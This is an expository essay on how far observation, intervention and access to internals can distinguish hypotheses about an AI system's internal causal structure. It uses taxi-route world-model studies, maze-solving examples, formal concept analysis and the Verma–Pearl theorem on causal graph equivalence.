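# Which hypotheses about an AI system's internal causal structure observations can tell apart

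## What does it mean to tell two hypotheses about an AI system apart?

An AI system's outputs are easy to collect, but the process that produces them is often hard to see. Engineers, auditors and regulators want to know about that process: whether the system has learned how its surroundings work, what goal its choices serve, and whether the reasoning it prints has anything to do with its answer. A *hypothesis* about the system's internal causal structure is a candidate account of the process, with or without exact numbers filled in. Evidence, however much there is, can decide between two hypotheses only if they lead to different observations. The theory of which hypotheses can be told apart is called *identification*. Economists have worked on it since at least the 1930s, and it is now a standard part of causal inference. The mathematics is well settled, but no published work seems to have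 applied all of it to AI systems.

Two programs can give the same driving directions in Manhattan but compute them differently. One works out each turn from a street map. The other looks up the destination and the journey so far in a table that lists the next turn. If the table has a correct entry for every possible journey of up to 100 turns, including detours and wrong turns, the two programs give the same directions on all of those journeys. The table would be finite, so it could exist in principle, though no computer could hold it. A passenger couldn't tell from the directions which program was running, but an engineer could tell almost at once by reading the code.

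In real systems the table has gaps, and tests can reveal them. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, to predict the next turn of a taxi ride through Manhattan. They trained one model on shortest routes and another on random walks. On ordinary rides, the top-ranked next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time for both models, so the usual test could not tell them apart. When the researchers replaced about one turn in ten with a random legal one, the shortest-route model produced a valid ride in 8% of attempts and the random-walk model in 100%.

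They also asked whether even the better model contained a map. They drew the streets that its rides implied, got a tangle of physically impossible roads, and concluded that the models were very far from recovering the real street plan. Two years later Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk model and found a faithful map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could read the taxi's position from the model's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy, compared with 12.7% of intersections for a shortest-route model. They also overwrote the position signal with that of a different corner. The next turn then suited the new corner in 93% of 200 trials, against 8% when they wrote in a random corner. Most of the illegal turns came from a weak or noisy position signal, so the outputs had suggested a bad map even though the model had a good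 one.

### Causal models

A *structural causal model* makes a hypothesis of this kind exact. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) uses a definition with four parts: background variables, which are determined by factors outside the model and act as noise; the variables inside the model; a function for each inside variable, which computes it from some of the other inside variables and the background variables; and a probability distribution over the background variables. For example, a language model might write reasoning that points to yes or no, and then answer yes or no. In one possible causal model of this behavior, the reasoning copies some internal leaning, the answer copies the reasoning, and noise flips the answer one time in ten.

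A *causal graph*, such as leaning → text → answer, omits the functions and keeps only the arrows, which must not form a cycle. A *latent variable* is an unobserved variable that has effects in the system. The leaning is latent for a reader who sees only the text and the answer.

An *intervention* sets a variable from outside instead of letting its usual causes determine it. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, describe it as replacing one equation and leaving all the others unchanged. In their example, motivated people are more likely both to enrol in a job-training programme and to find work, so comparing graduates with everyone else mixes the programme's effect with that of motivation. Assigning places by lottery replaces the enrolment equation and leaves the employment equation unchanged.

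A *policy* is the rule that maps a system's history, and any goal it has been given, to actions, for example "after these turns, with this destination, go north with probability 0.7". A *world model* is a predictive model of how the environment responds to actions, such as "north from this corner leads to that one". It may be explicit or only implicit in the policy, and writers differ over which they mean. *Continuous Thought Machines (2025)* reserves the term for an internal representation. Vafa and colleagues count a model as having recovered the world when the sequences it can generate are exactly the legal ones, which is a condition on outputs alone. The random-walk taxi model still fails that standard, whether or not it contains a map. Beckmann and colleagues overturned the inference from that failure to a conclusion about the model's internals.

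### Three kinds of access

Whether an observer can tell two hypotheses apart depends heavily on what the observer is allowed to do. To illustrate this, here are three made-up hypotheses about the language model and its line of reasoning. In all three, the internal leaning is equally likely to be yes or no.

- *Scratchpad*: the text copies the leaning, and the answer copies the text with a 10% chance of a flip.
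- *By-product*: the text copies the leaning, and the answer copies the leaning, not the text, with a 10% chance of a flip.
- *Afterthought*: the answer copies the leaning, and the text copies the leaning with a 10% chance of a flip.

| | Text and answer agree | "Yes" answers once someone has set the text to "yes" | Leaning matches text | Leaning matches answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratchpad | 90% | 90% | 100% | 90% |
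| By-product | 90% | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Afterthought | 90% | 50% | 90% | 100% |

*Watching* means recording what the system does when left alone. It yields only the first column, which all three hypotheses fit equally well. More generally, Ansanelli, Wolfe and Spekkens (2024), in *Everything that can be learned about a causal structure with latent variables*, note that passive observation cannot distinguish a direct cause from a hidden common cause, even with just two visible variables. Observation can also leave the direction of an arrow undetermined. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, give the example of a classifier with enough data to learn the full joint distribution of features and labels. Even that distribution generally doesn't determine whether the labels cause the features or the reverse.

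*Intervening from outside* means setting the system's inputs, or any outputs that feed back into it. A language model reads its own text before it answers, so an operator can rewrite that text and see what follows. The second column shows that such interventions distinguish scratchpad from by-product and afterthought, but don't distinguish those two from each other. The forced detours in the taxi study were interventions of this sort.

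*Reading or changing internals* makes it possible to observe latent variables and intervene on them. The last two columns distinguish afterthought from by-product, although reading alone would not distinguish scratchpad from by-product. Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, used this kind of access on small models that navigate 4×4 grids. At each layer they erased the internal record of past directions. A model trained on random walks no longer needed that record from the eighth layer on, which suggests that by then it had a stable representation of its position. Models trained to produce shortest paths recovered only gradually across layers, and so seem to keep track of the path itself. This comparison is less clean than the one between the two imaginary direction-givers, because the models had learned different tasks and already behaved differently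 on larger grids, a difference that the internal evidence explained.

Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Bareinboim and colleagues arrange causal questions on a ladder of seeing (observation), doing (intervention) and imagining (counterfactuals). Access to a system's internals adds variables to observe and intervene on, but it does not amount to the third rung, which concerns what a particular run would have produced if the text had been different. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models (2016)* accordingly defines two kinds of equivalence between models. Under the first, no observation or intervention can distinguish the models. The second is stricter and also requires them to imply the same counterfactuals. Counterfactual questions are easier to answer for software than for patients, since an engineer who controls the random seed can often rerun the same case with one thing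 changed.

### Identifiability

Whether two hypotheses can be told apart therefore depends on the kind of access we have to the system. A *signature* is anything observable that a hypothesis either fits or does not fit, such as a test result, an independence between two variables, or a whole probability distribution. Two hypotheses are *indistinguishable* under a given kind of access when they fit exactly the same signatures available under it. Stronger access keeps the old signatures and adds new ones, so it can separate hypotheses that were indistinguishable before, and those already distinguishable remain so.

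It is relative, too, to the set of hypotheses that the observer admits in the first place. The usual definition has both dependencies built in. Maclaren and Nicholson (2019), in *What can be estimated?*, quote it from Pearl and Elias Bareinboim: a question Q about a causal model is *identifiable*, given a set of assumptions, if for any two models M₁ and M₂ that satisfy the assumptions,

P(M₁) = P(M₂) implies Q(M₁) = Q(M₂).

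P(M) is the distribution of observations that M produces. For another kind of access, we replace P(M) with the distributions that access reveals. Q can be as broad as "what is the whole model?" or as narrow as "does the text affect the answer?". A model is identifiable *up to* a stated set of changes if those are the only changes that leave the observations the same.

The taxi dispute shows how the admitted set of hypotheses can affect the conclusion. Vafa and colleagues considered whether their model had the right map and merely made slips. They took correct rides, corrupted turns at random at the model's own error rate, and redrew the streets these rides implied. The result was much closer to the real Manhattan than the model's map was, so they rejected the idea. But their control tested only a good map with random slips, and the right hypothesis was a good map with systematic ones. Beckmann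 and colleagues later found that the slips clustered deep into long rides, far from the goal, and arose when the signals for different corners interfered with one another.

*A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) simplifies identification further, defining it as a property of a binary relation between what one wants to know and what one observes. This lets us start from compatibility between hypotheses and observations, and use it to define a pair of maps, called a Galois connection, that sorts hypotheses into groups.

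### Unlimited data, finite data and computing time

"Can we tell?" runs together three questions with separate answers.

One question is whether unlimited data would tell the two hypotheses apart. This is the question of identifiability, a term the economist Tjalling Koopmans coined in 1949, and he separated it from questions about the variability of finite samples. If the answer is no, neither more data from the same kind of access nor more computing time will help. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, for almost all structural causal models, data from one rung of the causal ladder are not enough to answer questions on the rungs above.

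Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, give an example of hypotheses that observations could not tell apart. They trained image classifiers on 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits in which the colour of the ink went with the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. When the researchers edited single digits, the networks disagreed with the shape-based labels on 26% of edits, exactly as often as labels based on ink colour would. More pictures of the original kind could not have revealed this. The researchers also prove a lower bound on the error of any method that learns only from observations. In the worst case, the error is at least half the highest rate at which any two hypotheses that fit the data disagree about interventions. This bound depends on which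 situations ever occur in the data, so once the data cover those situations, further examples do not lower it.

The available data may not be enough to tell two hypotheses apart, even if they are distinguishable in principle. Identifiability means that exactly one answer fits the true distribution, but a finite sample only approximates that distribution. Maclaren and Nicholson point out that the answer may depend discontinuously on the distribution, so that a tiny error in the distribution produces a large change in the answer. They want to reserve "can be estimated" for cases where an answer exists, is unique and is stable. When the answer is stable, the number of runs still matters. A few dozen runs would usually be enough to distinguish the 90% from the 50% in the table, but distinguishing 50% from 50.1% would take millions.

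Two hypotheses may be distinguishable even when finding the lowest-cost experiment that distinguishes them is impractical. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that deciding whether any separating intervention exists below a given cost is NP-complete, even for simple models with yes-or-no variables. No known method for solving NP-complete problems stays fast as the problems grow.

Bynum, Ranganath and Cho (2026), in *Computational Identifiability*, define identifiability to include limits on data and computation. A question is identifiable if some estimator in a chosen family can answer it to within an error ε with probability at least 1 − δ, given a finite sample and a prior distribution over causal models. They search for such an estimator by training one. This gives usable results where no theorem exists, but the results hold only for that prior and that family, and a failed search does not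 show that the question has no answer.

### Partial recovery

Observations that cannot identify which hypothesis is correct can still answer a particular question about the system. *Learning Structural Causal Models through Deep Generative Models (2024)* separates recovering the causal graph, recovering the full model, and recovering a single quantity such as the effect of a treatment. Sometimes the single quantity can be recovered when the graph and the full model cannot. In the table, an auditor who may rewrite the text but not look inside the model cannot tell the by-product and afterthought hypotheses apart. But both imply that the text has no effect on the answer, and whether it has an effect is most likely what the auditor wanted to know.

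Khanzadeh and colleagues turn this into a procedure. It lists all candidate hypotheses that fit the observations, runs an intervention on which some of them disagree, and removes those that the outcome contradicts. It repeats this until no permitted intervention within a fixed limit can distinguish the remaining hypotheses. Many may remain, but if the true hypothesis was on the list, they all correctly predict the outcome of every permitted intervention within that limit, including those nobody ran. For the digit classifiers, the procedure took an average of 13.6 edits per image. When the true hypothesis was missing because the network bypassed an internal unit that every candidate relied on, the guarantee for interventions on that unit could fail without warning. Twenty random checks were enough to refute 69% of those guarantees.

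Sometimes observations can only narrow an answer to a range. The auditor who may only watch, for example, wants to know how often the model would answer "yes" if somebody always set the text to "yes". The text already says "yes" in half of all runs, and the model answers "yes" in 90% of those, which makes 45% of all runs. For the other half, the auditor hasn't seen how the model would answer if the text were "yes", so those runs could add anywhere from 0 to 50 percentage points. The rate is therefore between 45% and 95%. Basse and Bojinov, who treat missing data in the same way, call the set of values that remain possible the *identification region*. Here it contains both the 90% predicted by the scratchpad hypothesis and the 50% predicted by the other two.

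The auditor can shrink the region to a single value, 90%, by assuming that nothing hidden influences both the text and the answer. That value would be wrong if the by-product hypothesis were true, but further observation would never reveal the mistake, because an arrow from text to answer can by itself produce any pattern of agreement between them. The auditor would have to rewrite the text to discover it. Basse and Bojinov call an assumption *a priori irrefutable* if no possible observation could contradict it.

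## How does a Galois connection sort hypotheses by their observable signatures?

Each hypothesis either fits a signature or doesn't, so we can show how a few hypotheses and signatures match in a table of ticks and gaps. In a made-up example, a neural network steers a simulated mouse through mazes. The cheese was always in the top right corner during training, and the mouse now reaches it reliably. An auditor who can set up new mazes but can't look inside the network is considering four hypotheses.

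- h1: the network has a map of the maze and seeks the cheese.
- h2: it replays a stored route for each maze it trained on.
- h3: it has a map and seeks the top right corner.
- h4: it has a map and seeks the cheese, like h1, but keeps the map in different layers.

The auditor has three tests. In T1, the mouse passes if it solves the mazes it trained on. In T2, the auditor blocks a corridor on the usual route, and the mouse passes if it finds a way around. In T3, the auditor moves the cheese, and the mouse passes if it goes to the cheese's new location.

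| | T1: solves trained mazes | T2: reroutes when a corridor is blocked | T3: follows the moved cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1: map, seeks cheese | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| h2: stored route | ✓ | | |
| h3: map, seeks corner | ✓ | ✓ | |
| h4: h1, built differently | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

The ticks are predictions, which the auditor fills in before testing anything. To begin with, only passes count as signatures.

### Two maps and the closure laws

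For any set A of hypotheses, let A′ be the set of signatures that every hypothesis in A fits. For any set B of signatures, let B′ be the set of hypotheses that fit every signature in B. In the maze table, {h1, h3}′ is {passes T1, passes T2}, and {passes T2}′ is {h1, h3, h4}. After a test, the auditor uses the map from signatures to hypotheses to find which hypotheses fit everything the mouse has done so far.

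The two maps are linked by one fact:

A ⊆ B′ exactly when B ⊆ A′.

A ⊆ B′ means that each hypothesis in A fits every signature in B, and B ⊆ A′ means that each signature in B fits every hypothesis in A. The two are equivalent because both hold exactly when there is a tick in every cell where a row from A meets a column from B.

A pair of maps with this property is a *Galois connection*. Applying both maps in turn takes A to its *closure* A″, the set of all hypotheses that fit every signature the members of A share. Three laws follow from the equivalence alone.

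- *A ⊆ A″.* It is trivially true that A′ ⊆ A′. Setting B = A′ in the equivalence turns this into A ⊆ A″. By symmetry, B ⊆ B″ for signatures.
- *If A₁ ⊆ A₂, then A₁″ ⊆ A₂″.* We already have A₁ ⊆ A₂ ⊆ A₂″. The equivalence, with B = A₂′, gives A₂′ ⊆ A₁′. So a larger set of hypotheses shares fewer signatures, or at most the same ones. The map back reverses the order again, which gives the law.
- *Closing a second time adds nothing.* Since A ⊆ A″, reversing the order gives A‴ ⊆ A′. Applying B ⊆ B″ to B = A′ gives A′ ⊆ A‴. So A‴ = A′, and one more application of the map shows that the closure of A″ is A″ itself.

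These are textbook results, and *Introduction to Formal Concept Analysis and Its Applications in Information Retrieval* (Ignatov, 2017) includes most of them as exercises. Only the interpretation of the rows as hypotheses about an AI system is new here.

In the maze, only h1 and h4 fit all three signatures, so the closure of {h1} is {h1, h4}. The only signature h2 fits is passing T1, which all four hypotheses fit, so the closure of {h2} is all four hypotheses. This means that if the mouse has a map and seeks the cheese, its passes can rule out the stored route, but if it replays stored routes, its passes can't rule out any of the hypotheses.

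An auditor's evidence can narrow the hypotheses only to a closed set. *Noise-Disturbance Relation and the Galois Connection of Quantum Measurements* (Carmeli, Heinosaari and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard result behind this, that the closed sets on one side are exactly the sets that the map from the other side can produce. No record of passes could leave only h1, or leave h1 and h3 without h4.

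### Concepts and their lattice

The mathematician Rudolf Wille founded a field on such tables in the early 1980s. Ganter and Wille (1999), in *Formal Concept Analysis*, gave it its textbook. In their vocabulary the rows are objects, the columns are attributes, and the table is a formal context. A *formal concept* is a pair (A, B) with A′ = B and B′ = A. If we reorder the rows and columns suitably, it appears as a solid block of ticks that no further row or column could enlarge. The maze table has three:

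| Hypotheses | Signatures they share |
|---|---|
| h1, h4 | passes T1, T2 and T3 |
| h1, h3, h4 | passes T1 and T2 |
| h1, h2, h3, h4 | passes T1 |

A concept lies below another if its set of hypotheses is contained in the other's. Intersecting the sets of any two concepts gives the greatest concept below both, which combines the evidence for the two. Taking the union of the sets and then its closure gives the least concept above both, which keeps only the evidence they share. An order in which every two elements have a greatest element below both and a least element above both is a *lattice*. Here the lattice is a chain, because h3 has every tick that h2 has, and h1 has every tick that h3 has.

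In larger tables, the ordering of concepts branches. *The Topological Structures of the Orders of Hypergraphs* (Green, Joslyn and colleagues, 2025) lists ten concepts for a table with four rows and six columns. Ignatov notes that the maximum number of concepts is 2 to the power of the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. A table of thirty hypotheses and thirty signatures could therefore have more than a billion concepts, so listing them all soon becomes impractical as tables grow.

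Some tables can be made smaller without changing the shape of the lattice. *Ordered Sets for Data Analysis* (2019) describes how to do this by merging identical rows and deleting any column that has a tick in every row, or whose ticks are in exactly the rows where several other columns all have one. In the maze table, this merges h1 and h4 and removes T1.

Merging h1 and h4 is justified only for the auditor's present access. *Attribute Exploration of Gene Regulatory Processes* (Wollbold, 2011) traces the field's philosophical background to Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that our conception of a thing's conceivable practical effects is our whole conception of the thing. On that view, h1 and h4 are the same hypothesis if their only effects are a mouse's movements. But an engineer who edits the network's layers could produce different effects under h1 and h4, so even Peirce's view would then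 treat them as different hypotheses.

### Passes and failures

So far a failed test has counted for nothing. Formal concept analysis has a standard remedy, *dichotomic scaling*, which replaces each yes-or-no column with two columns, one for each answer. Aambø (2026), in *Possibilistic operators in Formal Concept Analysis as Kan extensions*, studies the table that holds the missing half, in which every gap has become a tick and every tick a gap. Put the two tables side by side and the closures shrink:

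| Starting hypothesis | Closure if only passes count | Closure if failures count too |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | h1, h4 | h1, h4 |
| h2 | h1, h2, h3, h4 | h2 |
| h3 | h1, h3, h4 | h3 |
| h4 | h1, h4 | h1, h4 |

The closure of each hypothesis is now its *indistinguishability class*, which contains the hypothesis and all those indistinguishable from it. This holds for any table in which every hypothesis predicts exactly one result on every test. A hypothesis g is in the closure of {h} exactly when g fits every observation that h fits. So g must predict h's result on each test, and because g predicts only one result per test, the rows for g and h are identical.

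The closure of a larger set can still include extra hypotheses. For example, h1, h2 and h4 share only the signature "passes T1", which h3 also has, so their closure includes h3. To exclude only h3, the auditor needs a compound signature such as "passes T3 or fails T2". *A General Theory of Concept Lattice (I)* (2019) allows any combination of the given attributes using "and", "or" and "not". Every union of indistinguishability classes is then closed, so the maze table has eight closed sets. It has seven if failures count as signatures but compound signatures are not allowed.

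Some hypotheses leave a result open. "It has a map, and its goal could be anything" fits both a pass and a failure on T3. A hypothesis *dominates* h1 if it fits every result that h1 fits, as this one does. The closure of a single hypothesis consists of the hypotheses that dominate it, so this vaguer hypothesis belongs to the closure of {h1} although its row is different. A failure on T3 may lead the auditor to reject h1 in favour of the vaguer hypothesis, but no result can refute the vaguer hypothesis without also refuting h1. Causal graphs without numbers usually leave results open in this way, because one graph can produce many probability distributions.

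Test results are often rates rather than passes and failures, so someone has to choose what counts as a tick. For gene activity in cells from arthritis patients, Wollbold set a separate threshold for each gene, counting readings above 5,710 as "on" for one and readings above 144 for another. If h1 predicted that the mouse would get round a blocked corridor 95% of the time and h4 predicted 80%, a pass mark of 50% would put them in the same class, whereas using the exact rate as the signature would separate them.

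Aambø also examines maps that replace "all" with "some", and one of these is useful for choosing what to test. While A′ contains the signatures that all the hypotheses in A fit, this map gives the signatures that at least one of them fits. Suppose the auditor has narrowed the hypotheses to h1 and h3. Both predict passes on T1 and T2, so those passes could not separate them, and a failure on either test would refute both. T3 would decide between them, because only h1 fits a pass and only h3 fits a failure.

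### Experiments and the pairs they fail to separate

The signature table has separate columns for "passes T3" and "fails T3", although a single experiment settles both. To plan experiments, the auditor needs a table with tests as rows and pairs of hypotheses as columns. A tick in this second table means that both hypotheses predict the same result, so the test does not separate them.

| | h1, h2 | h1, h3 | h1, h4 | h2, h3 | h2, h4 | h3, h4 |
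|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| T2 | | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ |
| T3 | | | ✓ | ✓ | | |

This relation also gives a Galois connection. For a set X of tests, X′ is the set of hypothesis pairs that no test in X separates. In the other direction, a set of pairs maps to the set of tests that separate none of them. The closure X″ therefore adds to X every test that separates only pairs X already separates.

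The closed sets of pairs are *equivalence relations*, once we count every hypothesis as agreeing with itself. If g agrees with h on a test, then h agrees with g, and if h also agrees with k, then g agrees with k. The same holds for agreement on several tests at once. An equivalence relation divides the list of hypotheses into classes, so each closed set of pairs sorts the hypotheses.

On the side of the experiments, a set is closed when every test outside it would separate some pair that the set leaves together. There are four such sets in the maze example:

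| Closed set of tests | Classes of hypotheses it leaves |
|---|---|
| T1 | {h1, h2, h3, h4} |
| T1, T2 | {h1, h3, h4}, {h2} |
| T1, T3 | {h1, h4}, {h2, h3} |
| T1, T2, T3 | {h1, h4}, {h2}, {h3} |

Every closed set of tests includes T1, because T1 separates none of the four hypotheses and adding it never changes how they are divided. T2 and T3 divide the hypotheses differently, and neither makes the other redundant. There are fifteen ways to divide four hypotheses into classes, but these tests can produce only four of them, and none of those four separates h1 from h4.

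Database theorists have used the same construction for decades, and *Database Dependencies and Formal Concept Analysis* (Baixeries, 2024) reviews the results. A column Y of a database *depends functionally* on a set of columns X if any two records that agree on all of X also agree on Y. The basic result, which Baixeries takes from Ganter and Wille's book, is that this holds exactly when, in a table of pairs like the one above, every pair with ticks for all of X also has a tick for Y. If the records are hypotheses and the columns are tests, a test that depends functionally on those already run is redundant.

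Researchers on rough sets, a theory of classification from incomplete descriptions, look for the smallest sets of attributes that produce the same classes as the full set. *Single Reduct Generation Based on Relative Indiscernibility of Rough Set Theory* (2012) calls an attribute dispensable if dropping it leaves the classes unchanged. In the maze, T1 is dispensable, and the auditor needs both T2 and T3.

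Whether a test is redundant depends on which hypotheses are on the list. Ignatov gives an example of five students, listed by gender, age, subject and mark. Gender depends functionally on mark, because the only two students with equal marks are both women. Ignatov attributes this to the small dataset, and one more student could break the pattern. Similarly, T1 is redundant only while every hypothesis on the auditor's list predicts that the mouse solves its trained mazes. If the list also included "it wanders at random", T1 would separate that hypothesis from the others.

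### Answerable questions

The auditor may only want to know whether the network has a map. A question like this is *answerable* from a set of tests if its answer is the same for any two hypotheses that the tests cannot tell apart.

We can tell from T2 alone whether the system has a map, because T2 gives one result for h1, h3 and h4, which all have a map, and a different result for h2, which has none. We can tell from T3 alone whether the system seeks the cheese, if we count following a stored route as not seeking it. We can't tell whether the system is built like h1 or like h4 even from all three tests, because h1 and h4 give the same results on all of them.

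To express this with the Galois connection, we treat the question as an imaginary test that reports the answer. The question is answerable from X exactly when this test is in the closure of X, meaning that an auditor who already has the results of X would learn nothing new from it. This follows by a short derivation from the database result that Baixeries reviews.

Some questions can be answered only if a test has a particular result. Suppose the auditor runs only T3 to find out whether the network has a map. If the mouse follows the cheese, h1 and h4 remain, and both include a map. If it doesn't, h2 and h3 remain, and only one of them includes a map. Basse and Bojinov distinguish a quantity that is identifiable *at* a particular observation from one that is identifiable *everywhere*. Here, whether the network has a map is identifiable at a pass on T3 but not at a failure.

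The rough-set approach, as in *Towards a logic of affordances* (2025), describes the same situation with two sets. The lower approximation of "has a map" contains the hypotheses whose classes lie wholly inside it, and the upper approximation contains those whose classes overlap it. After T3 alone, the lower approximation is {h1, h4} and the upper approximation is the whole list. When the two sets are equal, the observations settle whether the system has a map, whichever hypothesis is true.

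Adding tests never makes an answerable question unanswerable, but adding hypotheses can. To determine how the network is built, the auditor needs a test whose result would differ between h1 and h4. An engineer with access to the internals could overwrite the mouse's position in the layers where the map would be under h1. The mouse should then change course if h1 is true and continue as before if h4 is true.

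### Is this only a new name for identifiability?

One could argue that all this is identifiability in different notation. Basse and Bojinov define identifiability starting from a relation too, and prove that their definition covers the usual definitions for statistical models with and without a fixed set of parameters. Their condition is almost word for word that the answer is constant on every class.

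The sceptic is right that the connection can't separate any hypotheses by itself. Every separation in the maze example came from a tick or gap that the auditor had already put in the table. The fact that the concepts form a lattice is also uninformative, because every complete lattice is the concept lattice of some table. This is the converse half of the basic theorem of formal concept analysis, which Ignatov takes from Wille and Ganter. A lattice is complete if every collection of its elements has a greatest lower bound and a least upper bound, which is always true of a finite lattice. The form of the theory therefore doesn't rule out any hypothesis about how AI systems work.

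Carmeli and colleagues relate what a quantum device measures to how it disturbs the system, and call a measurement and a disturbance compatible if one device could do both. Anyone who knows every disturbance compatible with an unknown measurement can recover that measurement, up to further processing of its outcomes. This strong identification result comes from a theorem about quantum devices, and the Galois connection then extends the analysis from single measurements to collections of them. For AI systems, such results have to come from theorems about causal graphs, policies or networks. The rows of the table may be graphs sorted by the independences they imply, reward functions sorted by the behaviour they lead to, or neurons sorted by the inputs that activate them, and in each case filling in the table is the hard part.

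Recording which tests each hypothesis passes is still useful, because the auditor can trace a conclusion back to a single cell in the table. The auditor infers from a pass on T2 that the network has a map. This inference depends on the empty T2 cell in h2's row, which records that a mouse replaying stored routes should fail when a corridor is blocked. But the stored routes might include detours, like the giant table of driving directions that covers every wrong turn. Then h2 passes T2, its row becomes identical to h3's, and T2 no longer separates any hypotheses. Even all three tests together can't show whether the network has a map. The inference therefore depends on an assumption about how much the network can store, and examining that assumption would help the auditor more than running T2 many more times.

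The cell for h3 and T3 is just as easily changed. A corner-seeking mouse fails T3 only if the auditor moves the cheese to a spot off the mouse's path to the corner. Otherwise h3 also predicts a pass, and the test can't tell the two goals apart.

The auditor can also use the connection to find tests that are redundant for choosing among the listed hypotheses. Suppose the auditor proposes to block two corridors at once, and each of the four hypotheses predicts the same result for this test as for T2. The new test is then in the closure of T2 and can't separate any pair that T2 leaves together. It might still be worth running, because if the mouse passed T2 but failed the new test, no hypothesis on the list would fit, and the auditor would learn that the list was incomplete.

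Formal concept analysis has a procedure, called *attribute exploration*, for finding missing rows before any test takes place. As Wollbold describes it, an algorithm works out which implications hold in the table and presents them to an expert one at a time. The expert either accepts the implication or supplies a counterexample, which becomes a new row. The procedure ends with a non-redundant list of implications from which all the others follow.

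If we count only passes, the maze table raises two questions. The first is whether every plausible hypothesis predicts that the mouse solves its trained mazes. The auditor can accept this, having watched the mouse solve them. The second is whether every hypothesis that predicts passes on T1 and T3 also predicts a pass on T2. This holds for the four hypotheses on the list, but an expert might object that the network could store a separate route for each position of the cheese. Such a network would find the moved cheese (T3) but fail at a blocked corridor (T2). Once this fifth hypothesis is in the table, a pass on T3 no longer shows that the network has a map, and the auditor needs T2 as well.

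## Which causal graphs can passive observation separate?

Each row of a signature table can be a causal graph without numbers, with each column a probability distribution over the variables an auditor records. A graph gets a tick in a column if some choice of functions and noise would make it produce that distribution. The auditor changes nothing, but may record the network's internal quantities as well as its outputs. For now we assume that no unrecorded variable influences two of the recorded ones.

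Under these conditions, graphs differ in the *conditional independences* they imply. Variables a and c are independent given b if learning a doesn't change the probabilities of c for someone who already knows b.

### Chains, forks and colliders

In a *chain*, a → b → c, all of a's influence on c passes through b. The scratchpad hypothesis about the language model is the chain leaning → text → answer. The leaning and the answer usually agree, but if we know the text, also knowing the leaning doesn't help us predict the answer.

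In a *fork*, a ← b → c, the middle variable is a common cause. The by-product hypothesis is a fork, text ← leaning → answer. The text and the answer agree only because the leaning causes both, so they are independent given the leaning.

In a *collider*, a → b ← c, a and c are independent until we learn b. Suppose a content filter flags messages that are rude or contain a link, with occasional errors. Half of all messages are rude and half contain a link, independently. A flagged message that isn't rude almost certainly contains a link, but a flagged message that is rude contains one only about half the time. An auditor who looked only at flagged messages would wrongly conclude that polite messages are more likely to contain links in general.

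*d-separation* extends these three cases to graphs of any size. A path is a sequence of variables joined by arrows, whichever way the arrows point. A set S of variables blocks a path if either of these holds:

- the path has a chain or fork whose middle variable is in S;
- the path has a collider, and S contains neither the collider nor anything downstream of it.

If S blocks every path between a and c, then a and c are independent given S in every distribution the graph can produce. A computer can check in linear time whether S blocks every path (Verma and Pearl, *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, 1990).

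### The Verma–Pearl theorem

Verma and Pearl call two graphs equivalent if each can produce every distribution that the other can. In a signature table, equivalent graphs have identical rows. The chain a → b → c and the fork a ← b → c are equivalent, because

P(a) P(b | a) = P(a, b) = P(b) P(a | b).

We can therefore convert the probabilities for one graph into those for the other, leaving P(c | b) unchanged. The reversed chain a ← b ← c is equivalent to both. The collider isn't equivalent to any of these three graphs, because it makes a and c independent and they generally don't.

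By their theorem, any two graphs without cycles are equivalent exactly when they have the same *adjacencies* and the same *unshielded colliders*. Two variables are adjacent if an arrow joins them in either direction, and a collider a → b ← c is unshielded if no arrow joins a and c.

The proof starts by showing that two variables are adjacent exactly when no set separates them. Nothing can block a direct arrow, so adjacent variables have no separating set. If no arrow joins a and c, the set S of all their direct causes separates them. S blocks any path that enters a or c through a direct cause, so an open path would have to leave both along outgoing arrows and therefore contain at least one collider. Every collider on it would have to be in S or lead to something in S, and so lead to a or c. The collider nearest a is downstream of a and can't lead back to a without making a cycle, so it would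 have to lead to c, and a would be an indirect cause of c. By the same argument from the other end, c would be an indirect cause of a, which would make a cycle, so no path can be open.

Separating sets also identify the unshielded colliders. Suppose b is adjacent to both a and c, which are not adjacent to each other. Every set that separates a and c contains b if b is the middle of a chain or fork, and none does if b is a collider. Equivalent graphs have the same separating sets, so they must also have the same adjacencies and unshielded colliders. For the converse, Verma and Pearl show by induction that if two graphs share both, every open path in one has a matching open path in the other.

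Sometimes this fixes the direction of other arrows too. Suppose that flagging and deletion are adjacent in the content-filter example, and deletion is adjacent to nothing else. An arrow from deletion to flagging would create a new unshielded collider with rudeness, which would change the independences. The arrow must therefore run from flagging to deletion, so the auditor can learn its direction without intervening. *Inferring causality from passive observations* (Janzing, 2014) describes a real application to brain–computer interfaces, where conditional dependences in recordings supported a graph in which gamma-band oscillations influence the sensorimotor rhythm.

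### Three variables

For three labelled variables there are 25 graphs without cycles, and the theorem sorts them into 11 classes.

| Type of graph | Independences | Classes | Graphs per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arrows | all | 1 | 1 |
| One arrow | the third variable is independent of the other two | 3 | 2 |
| Chain or fork | the ends are independent given the middle | 3 | 3 |
| Collider | the ends are independent | 3 | 1 |
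| Three arrows | none | 1 | 6 |

In *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models*, Gillispie and Perlman (2013) counted the classes by computer for up to ten variables. Four variables give 185 classes, and ten give about 1.1 × 10¹⁸. The ratio of classes to graphs falls from 0.44 for three variables to 0.268 for ten, and seems to level off near 0.267, so an average class has fewer than four members. In *On the number and size of Markov equivalence classes*, Schmid and Sly (2022) proved that the ratio approaches a positive constant and that the expected size of the class containing a randomly chosen graph stays bounded as the number of variables grows.

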